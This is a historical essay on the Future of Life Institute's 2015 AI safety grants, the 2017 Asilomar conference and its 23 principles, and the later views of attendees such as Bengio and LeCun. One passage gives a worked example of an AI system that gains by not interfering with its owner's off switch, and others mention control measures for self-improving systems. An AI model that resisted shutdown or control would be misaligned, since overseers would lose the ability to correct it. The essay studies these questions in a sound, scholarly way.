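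The largest award by far was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre under Nick Bostrom. According to University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the award would make Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human machines. If the total was $7 million, the other 36 awards averaged about $150,000, usually spread over two or three years. Heather Roff, who had spoken in Puerto Rico, received $136,000 to study human control of autonomous weapons, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. AI Impacts, a small group that later surveyed AI researchers, received $49,310. Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) said this would pay for another year of the group's work.

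These were small sums for a university laboratory. GiveWell spoke to several applicants who were thinking of withdrawing because the money hardly justified the effort of applying. They stayed in, but some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. GiveWell suspected that this was partly due to the pressure on budgets, which it thought also helped explain why few of the funded projects dealt with deep learning (the training of large neural networks), the branch of AI that was advancing fastest.

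### Three projects from mainstream AI

Several awards went to organisations that had worried about AI for years, including Bostrom's institute and MIRI. Grants to established computer scientists are better evidence of whether the programme brought new people to the subject.

Thomas Dietterich, the AAAI president who had attended the conference, received $200,000 to study what he called "unknown unknowns". Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, explains that a program trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object treats those as the only kinds there are, so it will mistake anything new for one of them. A driverless car with this flaw could misidentify an unfamiliar object with high confidence. Dietterich's team tested a standard method, the random forest, on unfamiliar classes and found that more training data increased its confidence in wrong answers.

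The team proposed giving each object an anomaly score and sounding an alarm when the score passed a threshold, at which point the car might slow down and pull over. In 2016 the team published a mathematical explanation of why such detectors learn from surprisingly few examples. Setting the threshold was harder, because nobody can collect examples of every object a car might meet. In 2018 the team presented a solution that needs only labelled examples of familiar objects, an unlabelled sample from the real world, and an estimate of what fraction of that sample is unfamiliar objects.

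Suppose, for example, that 100 objects in a sample of 1,000 are new. In the labelled data, 95 percent of familiar objects score below a certain threshold, which comes to 855 of the 900 familiar objects in the sample. If 856 objects in the whole sample score below it, about one of them is new, and the alarm has caught the other 99 new objects. The method still catches the promised share of new objects if the estimate of their number is too high.

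Vincent Conitzer, then at Duke University, also received $200,000. He wanted to build moral judgement into AI systems by asking people to make ethical choices and training a program to find the pattern in their answers. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* that Conitzer's best early program predicted people's ratings of moral wrongness on a five-point scale 55 percent of the time, against 20 percent for random guessing. He and his colleagues published the general approach in a paper for AAAI's 2017 conference. They also surveyed people on whether a computer should make decisions such as who receives a donated kidney.

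Fear of a catastrophe was not Conitzer's reason for taking the money. He told an interviewer that AI wiping out humanity was not a viable threat and would not be one for a long time, and Kumar adds that his team was not trying to prevent it. But Conitzer thought human-like AI might be only decades away and that it made sense to think about it "a little bit ahead". Andrew Ng might have agreed with him about the threat but disagreed with his view of human-like AI.

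Dan Weld of the University of Washington worked on programs that explain their decisions, a project that someone with no opinion about superintelligence could find worthwhile. In the Future of Life Institute's *Explainable AI*, he described a back-and-forth dialogue in which a person could question a system too complex to understand completely. He later argued in print that people should not trust AI software until it is intelligible, either because its model is simple enough to read or because it can explain itself. His examples included driverless cars and programs that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes.

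### Open Philanthropy's review of April 2017

Open Philanthropy, the funder, reviewed the projects in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), when they had been running for about a year and a half. Most of the judgements came from Lempel and Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI to run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy. Both had therefore taken part in the process they were assessing, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. The review is still franker than most funders' reports, perhaps because it does not name the projects it criticises.

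Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the programme. He had little confidence in these judgements because he hadn't studied the projects in depth. Eight other grants had gone to people or groups within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had long taken AI risk seriously. The reviewers thought these recipients would probably have done something similar anyway. The reviewers were also unenthusiastic about six projects on policy and strategy.

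Open Philanthropy separately assessed what its own $1,186,000 contribution had achieved. About eight projects had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. Their first-year reports suggested that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Amodei had also argued for eleven proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four eventually won grants they would probably not have received without his support.

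The review repeated FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops for the whole programme. These figures measure activity and are weak evidence of whether the programme converted mainstream researchers. FLI counted any workshop in which a grantee took part, regardless of who organised it, and Kumar lists five for Dietterich alone. The paper count includes work on conventional machine learning problems.

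Open Philanthropy found it difficult to assess the grant's success because the main purpose had been to build a field. Its staff believed the programme had made AI safety more respectable and prompted researchers in neighbouring areas to consider what they could contribute, but they didn't know how large these effects were and couldn't separate them from the effects of everything else happening in AI. They also thought the competition would have gone ahead without their money, so they could claim credit for only a small part of whatever it achieved.

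According to the review, FLI's work may also have affected government research funding. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Stuart Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell argued for putting language similar to FLI's into one of the agency's calls for proposals. The reviewers wondered whether DARPA, the American military's research agency, had started its explainable AI programme for related reasons, but had no evidence of a connection.

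They had also become more worried about relabelling, in which a researcher describes a project in the vocabulary of AI safety but does the same work he or she would have done anyway. Readers can seldom tell from an abstract whether this has happened. For example, Stefano Ermon of Stanford won a grant to find methods of reasoning about probability with guarantees of accuracy. Such methods could prevent a catastrophic failure, but computer scientists would also want them for other reasons.

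Open Philanthropy did not report how many grantees kept working on the subject. It was too early to know, because many of the projects had at least another year to run. Later records exist for some individuals. Dietterich's grant began in 2015 and lasted three years at most, yet *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2021) still presented work on detecting unfamiliar objects, and in 2024 he gave a progress report on the same problem at IJCAI. Conitzer now directs a laboratory on cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon and leads technical work at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, according to the institute's *Vincent Conitzer*. Both men are prominent and easy to trace, so they are a poor guide to what the average grantee did.

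### Holden Karnofsky's change of mind

Open Philanthropy might not have contributed if Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and helped lead the new project, had still held his 2012 opinion. That year he published a long critique of MIRI, the organisation that had done most to promote the alignment problem. He gave particular weight to the point that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed its arguments. He inferred that computer scientists had a strong counterargument but hadn't bothered to state it.

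MIRI imagined future AI as an agent that pursues goals in the world, whereas Karnofsky thought it would more naturally be a tool that works out an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. A tool seemed much less likely to escape control. His friends in technical jobs found the idea intuitive, and he supposed that the experts were thinking something similar.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (September 2016) listed reports from the Puerto Rico conference among several reasons he had given up this view. The longer account he published with it, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the reasons in order. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in AI and began to suspect that their colleagues had no particular objection to MIRI's arguments and were just not interested in them. By June 2014 he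 had published his guess that the lack of activity was unjustified.

Karnofsky said his "most dramatic update" came from the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later that year. He had expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Instead, Russell agreed publicly that there was an alignment problem, Karnofsky found the criticisms he read unconvincing, and none of the AI researchers among the critics used his own argument about tools.

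Open Philanthropy had meanwhile paused its investigation to wait for FLI's conference. Lempel attended on its behalf, along with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised it and later received one of the FLI grants. Karnofsky called what they reported "another major update". He was impressed that, as far as he could tell, the experts had met people worried about AI risk face to face and no devastating counterargument had emerged. He didn't regard the open letter as an endorsement of *Superintelligence*, because the letter was too broad.

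Some invented numbers show how much this inference depends on who was in the room. Suppose that Karnofsky thought it equally likely that the experts did or did not have a strong counterargument. If they had one, suppose there was a 30 percent chance that the conference would end without his representatives hearing it. If they had none, there was a 90 percent chance that his representatives would hear nothing he found strong. After a report that nobody had produced one, he should have cut his estimate from 50 percent to 25:

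(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

If most people with good objections had stayed at home, the chance of hearing nothing even if a strong counterargument existed might have been 80 percent instead of 30, and Karnofsky's estimate should have fallen only to about 47 percent. Ng, for one, does not appear among the guests. But Karnofsky was not relying only on people FLI had chosen to invite, because he had other evidence, including his friends in machine learning and the published criticisms of Bostrom's book.

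This is among the better-documented changes of mind connected with the conference. Karnofsky had publicly stated the opposite opinion, he could say which of his beliefs had proved wrong, and Open Philanthropy was already calling the conference "a major update" in early 2015, well before he wrote his full account. But he was a funder, not a scientist, and he relied on reports of an event he didn't describe attending. He had also mostly changed his mind before the conference, which he ranked as confirming the change and as less of a cause than a book. During the same years he learned more about machine learning, came to think better of effective altruists, and saw MIRI improve as an organisation.

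Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* recounts that, after the FLI grant, the funder decided AI risk might justify a full-time member of staff and gave Dewey a trial. In 2016 Karnofsky argued that the cause was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. A funder with a large endowment can affect what many scientists work on, whether or not they went to Puerto Rico.

### What an application shows about belief

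Researchers apply for grants because they need money, and FLI's call was broad enough that almost anyone in AI could find a topic in it. Moshe Vardi, for example, won $69,000 for a one-day meeting on AI and jobs. Years later he signed the letter asking for a pause in AI training, though he disagreed with nearly all of it. Applying showed that a researcher was willing to be associated with FLI and its subject, which was significant in 2015 because some researchers had feared for their reputations. But a researcher could apply and still think that talk of extinction was nonsense.

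The grants were small, which makes greed a less convincing explanation for senior professors' involvement. Many projects had budgets of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. The head of a large laboratory could have found more money elsewhere with less trouble. But a young researcher or a tiny non-profit might not have been able to do the work without the money.

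Dietterich kept working on the problem of unfamiliar objects after his grant ended, which is stronger evidence of his views than accepting the money. But it shows that he found the problem important, which is different from thinking that AI may destroy humanity. In the slides for his 2024 talk, *AI in Open Worlds*, he traced the theme to Eric Horvitz's presidential address to AAAI in 2008, seven years before the conference. The Future of Life Institute's announcement of the awards, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, quotes him as saying that its grant would "launch" his work on the subject. Both can be true if the grant paid for a project on a question that the field had already raised.

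The roughly 260 unsuccessful applicants could help show whether applicants were motivated by a belief that AI safety mattered or by money. If many of them later studied AI safety without FLI's support, money was not their only motive. A researcher could also compare the teams just above the panel's cut-off with those just below it, since they were probably similar in quality. The comparison would count each team's safety papers in the five years before 2015 and the five years after the grants ended. If the funded teams increased their output much more than the others, the grants were probably the cause.

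The small number of teams would make the result hard to interpret. Suppose that six of the eight teams just above the funding line were still working on safety five years later, and three of the eight just below it. Even if the grants had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the funded teams about one time in six. The comparison would also measure the effect of the grants, not of the conference. To learn whether Puerto Rico had influenced anyone, the researcher would need to know which applicants had attended and what they had worked on before they were invited.

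In 2015, FLI gave Open Philanthropy every proposal and the panel's written reports, which could have been used for a follow-up of the unsuccessful applicants. Neither organisation appears to have published one, even with the names removed, and GiveWell says it cannot share the rejected proposals.

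## Asilomar, January 2017

FLI held its second conference at Asilomar in the first week of January 2017, when most of the projects it had funded were a little over a year old. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers wanted to discern "the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". They planned to draft a list of principles and ask the guests to vote on each one. This let guests reject individual principles, whereas in Puerto Rico they had been given one short letter to sign or not, so the vote could show that there was no shared vision.

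### Two days with the grant-holders

FLI's grant recipients arrived two days before everyone else. The programme in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists 25 people who gave talks about their grants on 4 and 5 January. Participants also argued about long-term questions. Dietterich, Selman, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed whether anyone would ever build human-level AI. Another panel debated "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff", meaning how quickly an intelligence explosion would unfold, if one happened at all. On the second day Amodei, Yudkowsky and three others discussed what could go wrong with AGI. In Puerto Rico such questions had taken up little more than one session and Russell's talk.

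Krakovna (2017), in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, summarised the technical work for the larger audience. One group of projects dealt with value learning, the problem of giving a machine human values that nobody can write down in full. Russell proposed reversing reinforcement learning, so that the machine starts with people's behaviour and infers the goals, expressed as a reward, that would explain it. Owain Evans of FHI pointed out that people often act inconsistently or against their own interests, so a system that assumed all their behaviour served their goals would learn their mistakes as goals.

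A system that is unsure of its goal might also accept being switched off, which the research-priorities document had listed as an open problem in 2015. Suppose a household robot puts the chance that its owner would welcome some action at 70 percent. A welcome action is worth 10 points and an unwelcome one costs 20. If the robot acts without letting the owner intervene, it can expect

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

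If the owner can switch it off, and does so only when the action is unwelcome, the robot can expect

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. The benefit of doing so shrinks as the robot becomes surer of its own judgement, or if the owner often makes mistakes. Slate Star Codex reported that the technical guests thought such systems were possible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up. A computer scientist could find that problem interesting without having an opinion about extinction.

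### The main conference

The other guests arrived on the evening of Thursday 5 January and left after lunch on Sunday. Friday's sessions were mostly about economics. Andrew Ng, who had not been in Puerto Rico, joined a panel on how AI was automating work, the danger he considered most realistic. On Saturday morning Hassabis, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Yann LeCun of Facebook gave talks on creating human-level AI, and Bengio and Etzioni sat on the panel that followed. The afternoon session, "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", had almost the same title as the one in 2015, and Bostrom and Tallinn were again among the speakers. Ng, LeCun and Etzioni neither spoke nor sat on a panel at that session. The subject on Sunday morning was law, policy and ethics.

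Published attendance figures differ. The Wikipedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* gives a figure of more than 100. *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (2017), published by IIIM, an Icelandic institute whose director attended, gives 150. The Future of Life Institute's booklet *Participants & Attendees* (2017) has 149 biographies, and the caption to the group photograph, which also lists people missing from the picture, adds ten more people, one of them unidentified. The total of 159 is about twice the attendance in Puerto Rico.

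FLI reached more of the field this time. Bengio and LeCun, who later took opposite sides on how dangerous AI is, had signed the 2015 letter but had not attended the Puerto Rico conference. Both came to Asilomar, as did Norvig and Etzioni. AAAI's president, Rao Kambhampati, also attended, along with three of his predecessors. Seven of the nine mainstream professors from Puerto Rico returned, so they presumably found the first meeting worthwhile. One of them, Tomaso Poggio, directed an MIT research centre that was among the sponsors.

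People from organisations concerned with existential risk made up a smaller share of the guests than in 2015. By their biographies, 27 of the 149 worked for, were associates of or had helped to found FLI, FHI, MIRI or CSER. That is 18 percent, down from about a quarter, even though this count also includes part-time associates. But FLI now had financial ties to many of the other guests. If the 25 speakers from the grants workshop are added and nobody is counted twice, 46 of the 159 guests belonged to one of these organisations or had received FLI money.

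### How the guests made 23 principles

FLI's staff read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology. They then shortened the list by merging overlapping items. Before the conference, they surveyed attendees for improvements and additions, and revised the list substantially in response.

At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They improved some principles, added several new ones, and produced competing versions of others. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only those that at least 90 percent supported, which left 23 principles.

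The small groups differed widely. Slate Star Codex's author sat at a table whose moderator, a Harvard professor, explained the moral reasoning behind each suggestion and led everyone to "what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer". Friends at other tables told him that some people rolled their eyes at the project and others became emotional about it. At a few tables, he heard, people "did everything short of come to blows". His table is slight evidence that discussion changed opinions, at least on wording, though it may also show that people defer to a good moderator.

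FLI's account of the process omits several figures that would help interpret the vote, including how many candidate principles failed and how many people answered the final survey. The procedure also favoured cautious wording, because drafters who offer several versions of a sentence and keep whichever passes a 90 percent threshold will tend to end up with the one that gives people least to object to.

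The 90 percent threshold applied to each principle separately, so a smaller share of the guests may have agreed with the whole list. If 150 people voted, as many as 15 could have rejected each principle. That allows 345 rejections across the 23 principles, or more than two per person, so it is possible that nobody at the conference supported all 23. Later signatories could only endorse the list as a whole.

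### The five principles on long-term risk

Eighteen of the 23 principles concern research practice and ethics, including privacy, legal responsibility and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups the last five under "Longer-term Issues". These five go well beyond the 2015 letter, which did not contain the word "risk".

Principle 19, "Capability Caution", commits signatories to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", on the grounds that there is no consensus. Signatories should therefore not claim that machines will never match people, though they need not expect that machines will. No corresponding principle warns against assuming that this will happen soon.

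Under principle 20, "Importance", signatories accept that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and that people should manage it with appropriate care and resources. The change could be for the better, so a researcher who expected AI to cure most diseases and endanger nobody could agree.

Catastrophic and existential risks appear by name only in principle 21, "Risks". Signatories agree that such risks require planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so the effort signatories commit to depends on their own estimate of the probability, and people with very different estimates could sign honestly. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, a signatory who thought AI had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would expect 75 million deaths and should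 want an enormous programme of prevention. Another who put the chance at one in 100 million would expect 75 deaths, which might justify a small research grant. Someone who put it at zero would not be committed to any effort.

Principle 22, "Recursive Self-Improvement", has the strictest language. Signatories agree that systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Such rapid self-improvement is the intelligence explosion that the AAAI panel doubted in 2009. Someone who shared those doubts could still sign, expecting that nobody would ever build such a system. The signatories did not specify what the measures should be or who would enforce them.

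Under Principle 23, "Common Good", anyone who develops superintelligence must follow "widely shared ethical ideals" and aim to benefit everyone, not just a single country or organisation. The principle therefore allows superintelligence to be built. FLI later took a stricter position, publishing a statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

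Signing these five principles took more conviction than signing the 2015 letter. A professor who had told students that existential risk from AI was a fantasy would have had to explain endorsing a principle that called for planning against it. But four of the five contain a "could", an "expected" or an unmet condition that lets a sceptic agree without conceding much, and the fifth commits signatories only to keeping an open mind.

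### Two ways to reach 90 percent

Suppose that 150 people answer the final survey and 135 of them, or 90 percent, approve a principle. If 132 of them, or 88 percent, had already approved it before the conference, the net gain is three people:

135 − 132 = 3

If only 60, or 40 percent, had approved it beforehand, the net gain is 75 people, half of everyone present:

135 − 60 = 75

In the first case the conference recorded an existing agreement, and in the second it was followed by a remarkable change of opinion. The organisers would announce the same result in both cases, because the final vote does not show what people thought before they came.

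FLI's survey of attendees before the conference might have distinguished the two cases, but FLI does not appear to have published the results. Its accounts of the process give no percentages from that survey, and only the 90 percent threshold from the final one.

Even the missing figures might not show whether the guests were persuaded, because the drafters changed the principles between the two surveys. If 40 percent of the guests approved a draft stating that advanced AI "will" transform life on Earth, and 90 percent later approved a version with "could", the new wording might explain the entire increase. To measure persuasion, FLI would have had to ask about the original wording again at the end and compare each person's two answers. Comparing totals is not enough, since a net gain of three could mean that ten people came to support a principle and seven turned against it.

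These problems matter less for FLI's stated aim. If the organisers only wanted to know whether the guests shared a vision, it didn't matter whether they had formed it before or during the conference. The vote showed that nearly all of the guests could accept certain statements. It is weaker evidence of what "the AI community" thought, because FLI chose the guests and had funded some of them.

### What participants said about the principles

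After the conference, FLI published comments and interviews in which signatories discussed the principles. They disagreed most clearly over capability caution. Dan Weld, who held an FLI grant, said that as a scientist he naturally opposed unjustified assumptions, but added that "this principle bothers me". He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he considered that concern a distraction from unemployment and from terrorists who might misuse AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wanted researchers to go further and assume that AI would become as capable as possible, much as cryptographers prepare for the worst case.

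Others changed the emphasis of a principle when they explained it. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who advised governments on AI, expected profound change even before AI became "advanced". Bengio supported sharing the wealth from AI partly for safety, since he thought people in a more equal world would be less likely to misuse AI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales worried about the "stupid AI" that armies were about to deploy, which could not tell soldiers from civilians.

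Selman gave the most positive account of change. In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), he said there was "much more agreement" about AI safety than in Puerto Rico, and called the progress of the past two years "very dramatic". He had a good basis for comparison because he had chaired the 2009 panel and attended both FLI conferences, but he was on the organising committee and held an FLI grant. At least 75 of the guests had not been in Puerto Rico, so some of the extra agreement could have come from the change in who attended.

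Selman's reasons for signing do not suggest that Asilomar changed his mind. He recalled that people at the lunchtime discussions had reacted to most of the principles with "well of course this sounds good". On catastrophic risk, he was "quite certain it's not zero", and he thought that even a small chance of such a large harm deserved serious attention from some researchers, though not all. This is close to the insurance argument in the 2015 research-priorities document. He did describe one change in the field, saying that AI researchers had not worried much about aligning machines with human values until Russell drew their attention to it.

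Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, was more critical. He told FLI in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017) that he had signed because the list was "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier ones from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE. He already knew many of the positions and arguments, and enjoyed meeting people most. But some remarks surprised him, and he recalled Kurzweil saying on stage that even a perfect AI would leave society with the problem of people abusing its power.

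Lin objected mainly to the word "commensurate" in principle 21. He argued that an expected-value calculation can justify almost anything if the possible loss is large enough. For example, the one-in-100-million risk that came to 75 expected deaths would come to 100 million if someone also counted 10 quadrillion people who might live in future centuries. AI would then take priority over nearly every present-day problem. Lin didn't say how planners should treat such risks, but he was right that the signatories had not agreed on a method.

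He also doubted that the ethical ideals in principle 23 were widely shared, and asked whose ethics would prevail if they were not. He told Conn, in discussing the principle about research culture, that "there is no AI community", only programmers, roboticists, data scientists and others with no common training or professional code. If he was right, a conference would have struggled to identify a vision that the community shared.

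Conn asked Lin what he would have said a year earlier. He answered that he would have been more optimistic, but the recent American election had made him doubt that ethical norms would hold. His view had changed because of national politics, not the conference. Conn did not ask either man whether his worry about catastrophic risk had changed during the conference.

### Criticisms and replies

Gizmodo, like Slate Star Codex, found the principles vague. It noted that developers could violate them without consequences, and that nobody had arranged to enforce or update them. Anthony Aguirre, the FLI co-founder, told Gizmodo that vagueness was useful at this stage. "We hope people will interpret it in many ways," he said of the goal of "beneficial intelligence." He mainly wanted developers to think about the consequences of their work as well as its performance.

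Aguirre's reply is reasonable if the list was meant to start a discussion. But if people interpret a sentence in many ways, their agreement with it is poor evidence that they share a vision. As an example of the same difficulty, Lin told Gizmodo that people at Asilomar had talked a great deal about aligning AI with human values but very little about what those values were.

Lin argued that norms can work without legal penalties. The United States had not signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but by his account it followed the treaty anyway, because breaking such a strong norm would hurt it politically. Other governments can see whether a country is using landmines, but outsiders have a much harder time seeing whether a company has planned adequately for a risk whose size its own staff may dispute. Lin himself warned Conn that anyone who relied mainly on principles was "in for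 a rough ride".

Critics could also object that FLI chose who would write and vote on principles meant for everybody. FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles*, a short page about its conferences, openly describes them as "invite-only" and argues that meetings of experts improve common understanding. Aguirre said FLI wanted varied participants but also wanted to rely on the knowledge of people who develop AI. Organisations that already took existential risk seriously also contributed to the text. CSER (2017) quoted its director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as saying that its researchers and advisers had helped to "develop and agree" the principles.

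After the vote, the Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* invited public comments on each principle, with moderators to keep the debate civil, and anyone could sign the principles online. People who had not been invited to the conference could then object, but the guests had already fixed the wording.

The most serious gap was geographical. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo is the only person in FLI's booklet whose main post was clearly outside Europe, North America and Australia, though Ng worked for a Chinese company and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, of Princeton, was also a fellow of a research centre in Jerusalem. According to Slate Star Codex, the guests realised during a discussion of arms races that they lacked good contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers, and the blogger asked any who were reading to get in touch. Two of the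 principles, on avoiding a race between developers and an arms race in autonomous weapons, would achieve little without China and Russia. FLI translated the list into Chinese and Russian, among other languages, which let Chinese scientists sign a Western text but gave them no part in writing it. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped for more partners around the world.

### Signatures, California and a return to Puerto Rico

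By 31 January 2017 more than 1,500 people had signed the principles, according to CSER. Gizmodo soon reported nearly 2,300 signatories, of whom 880, or 38 percent, worked in AI or robotics. FLI's page now gives a total of 5,720. The Wikipedia article counts 1,797 of these as AI and robotics researchers, so their share has fallen to 31 percent. Even if every guest at Asilomar signed, they make up less than 3 percent of the signatories.

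California's legislators voted unanimously to endorse the principles on 30 August 2018, as the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reported. FLI added that research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the list, which does not mean that the companies had adopted it. In June 2023 a member of the state assembly introduced a second resolution, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), which would have expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. It went to the judiciary committee that August.

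FLI returned to Puerto Rico for a third conference, Beneficial AGI 2019, which opened on 2 January 2019. Conn's page on the Asilomar meeting links to an events listing that gives the closing date as 7 April, probably a mistake for 7 January. The organisers now put AGI in the name of the conference, whereas in 2015 and 2017 they had scheduled less controversial subjects, such as jobs and law, around the sessions on human-level AI.

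## What people who attended in 2015 and 2017 later said and did

Of the guests at the first two conferences, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun make the most useful comparison, because their careers had much in common. Both helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton. Both signed FLI's 2015 letter without going to Puerto Rico, and both attended Asilomar in 2017. The programme published by the Future of Life Institute (2017) lists them on the same eight-person panel about human-level AI on 7 January, and 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) names both as signatories of the principles. Bengio has since become one of the most prominent scientists warning that people could lose control of AI, while LeCun is one of the most prominent sceptics.

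### What Bengio said in 2017 and in 2023

FLI interviewed Bengio soon after Asilomar. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said that the discussions of safe AI had "left a strong impression on me" and that he found Stuart Russell's technical proposals inspiring. He agreed when Conn suggested that he had thought less about AI safety before the conference. He also said that meeting the safety researchers, "not a community I really knew before", had helped him with a grant he was working on. Later that year Open Philanthropy gave his Montreal institute about $2.4 million for research on AI safety.

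He also thought most speakers had focused on systems that fail to do what their designers meant, and had said too little about people who misuse AI. He would have weakened the principle on aligning AI with human values, because he doubted anyone could guarantee perfect alignment. He signed anyway because he wanted to send a message and felt researchers had "some authority that we should be using".

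By the end of 2017 Bengio had praised the discussions, signed the principles and accepted money for safety research. It would have been reasonable to count him as a success for FLI, but he later said he had still believed then that AI research was on a good course.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio dated his change of mind to the winter and spring of 2023. He doesn't mention Asilomar in the essay. The earlier influence he mentions is Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which he read before publication. The book made him more aware of a possible existential risk, and he understood the argument intellectually, but he "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He still thought AI would turn out well if governments prevented discrimination and banned lethal autonomous weapons.

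Bengio gives several reasons why the argument had little effect on him. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his own laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. He expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before any danger arrived. He also assumed that systems so far in the future would work quite differently from existing ones, so it was hard to see how anyone could design safeguards yet. That last reason is close to Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. Bengio was glad that other people studied AI safety and was content to continue his own research. This position was compatible with both of the FLI texts he had signed.

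When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two its successes impressed him more. It had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then showed obvious progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had been trying for years to add to neural networks. He thought OpenAI had probably achieved this with more computing power, longer training and more or better data, without a fundamentally new principle. He had also spent over two years on his own method, which might close the remaining gap. He therefore cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

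He also took up an argument that Hinton had explained in a talk that May. The argument was that two people talking exchange about 39 bits a second, while computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster, so machines built on the same principles as human intelligence would soon exceed it. Bengio began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

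Bengio also suggests a psychological reason for the delay. AI researchers who accept the argument have to consider that their life's work may be destructive, and most people will look for reassurance before they face that. He told TIME that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. If he is right, this helps explain why a few days of good talks might impress researchers without otherwise changing them. But anyone can use the same explanation to dismiss a colleague who disagrees for good reasons. Bengio concedes that biases probably affect his own thinking too.

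His account is among the best evidence available about any of FLI's guests. He names the beliefs he gave up and the events that changed his mind, and he had little to gain by saying publicly that his career might have been a mistake. However, the account is still a recollection. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he wrote that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, which seems to conflict with his answer to Conn in 2017, unless he meant the effects of AI on society in general.

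Asilomar may have had a delayed effect on him. He met people there who worked on safety, so when his estimate of the timing changed, he already knew some of them and had heard their arguments. But he credits Russell's book with making him more aware of existential risk, and he could have read it without going to the conference.

Bengio has changed what he does as well as what he says. He has convened meetings with Chinese scientists, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to develop safer kinds of AI. In October 2025 he signed FLI's statement against developing superintelligence (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He told the podcast host Wiblin that "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him. This is the insurance argument from the 2015 research-priorities document. He could have accepted it at any time, but it became urgent for him only when he thought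 the danger might be close.

By September 2026 Bengio was also asking others to express their fears more carefully. Gulf News' *Panel warns apocalyptic AI rhetoric obscures real but uncertain technology risks* reports that, as co-chair of a United Nations scientific panel, he distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. He said that experts still disagreed about the extrapolations, and that people who shout about them invite others to shout back. Some critics think he neglects existing harms. According to Futurism, the journalist Alex Reisner complained that Bengio had spoken of catastrophes "three to 10 or 20 years" away without mentioning how fake videos were already affecting public debate.

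### Why LeCun was not persuaded

LeCun attended the same conference as Bengio and signed the same principles, but they took opposite sides in the Munk Debate, a public debate held in Toronto in June 2023. Bengio and Max Tegmark of FLI argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not.

LeCun objects partly to large language models, the technology that alarmed Bengio. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* (autumn 2025) reports that he considers them overrated and heading for a technological dead end. He also called Dario Amodei, another speaker at Asilomar, "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while building the systems that might lead to it.

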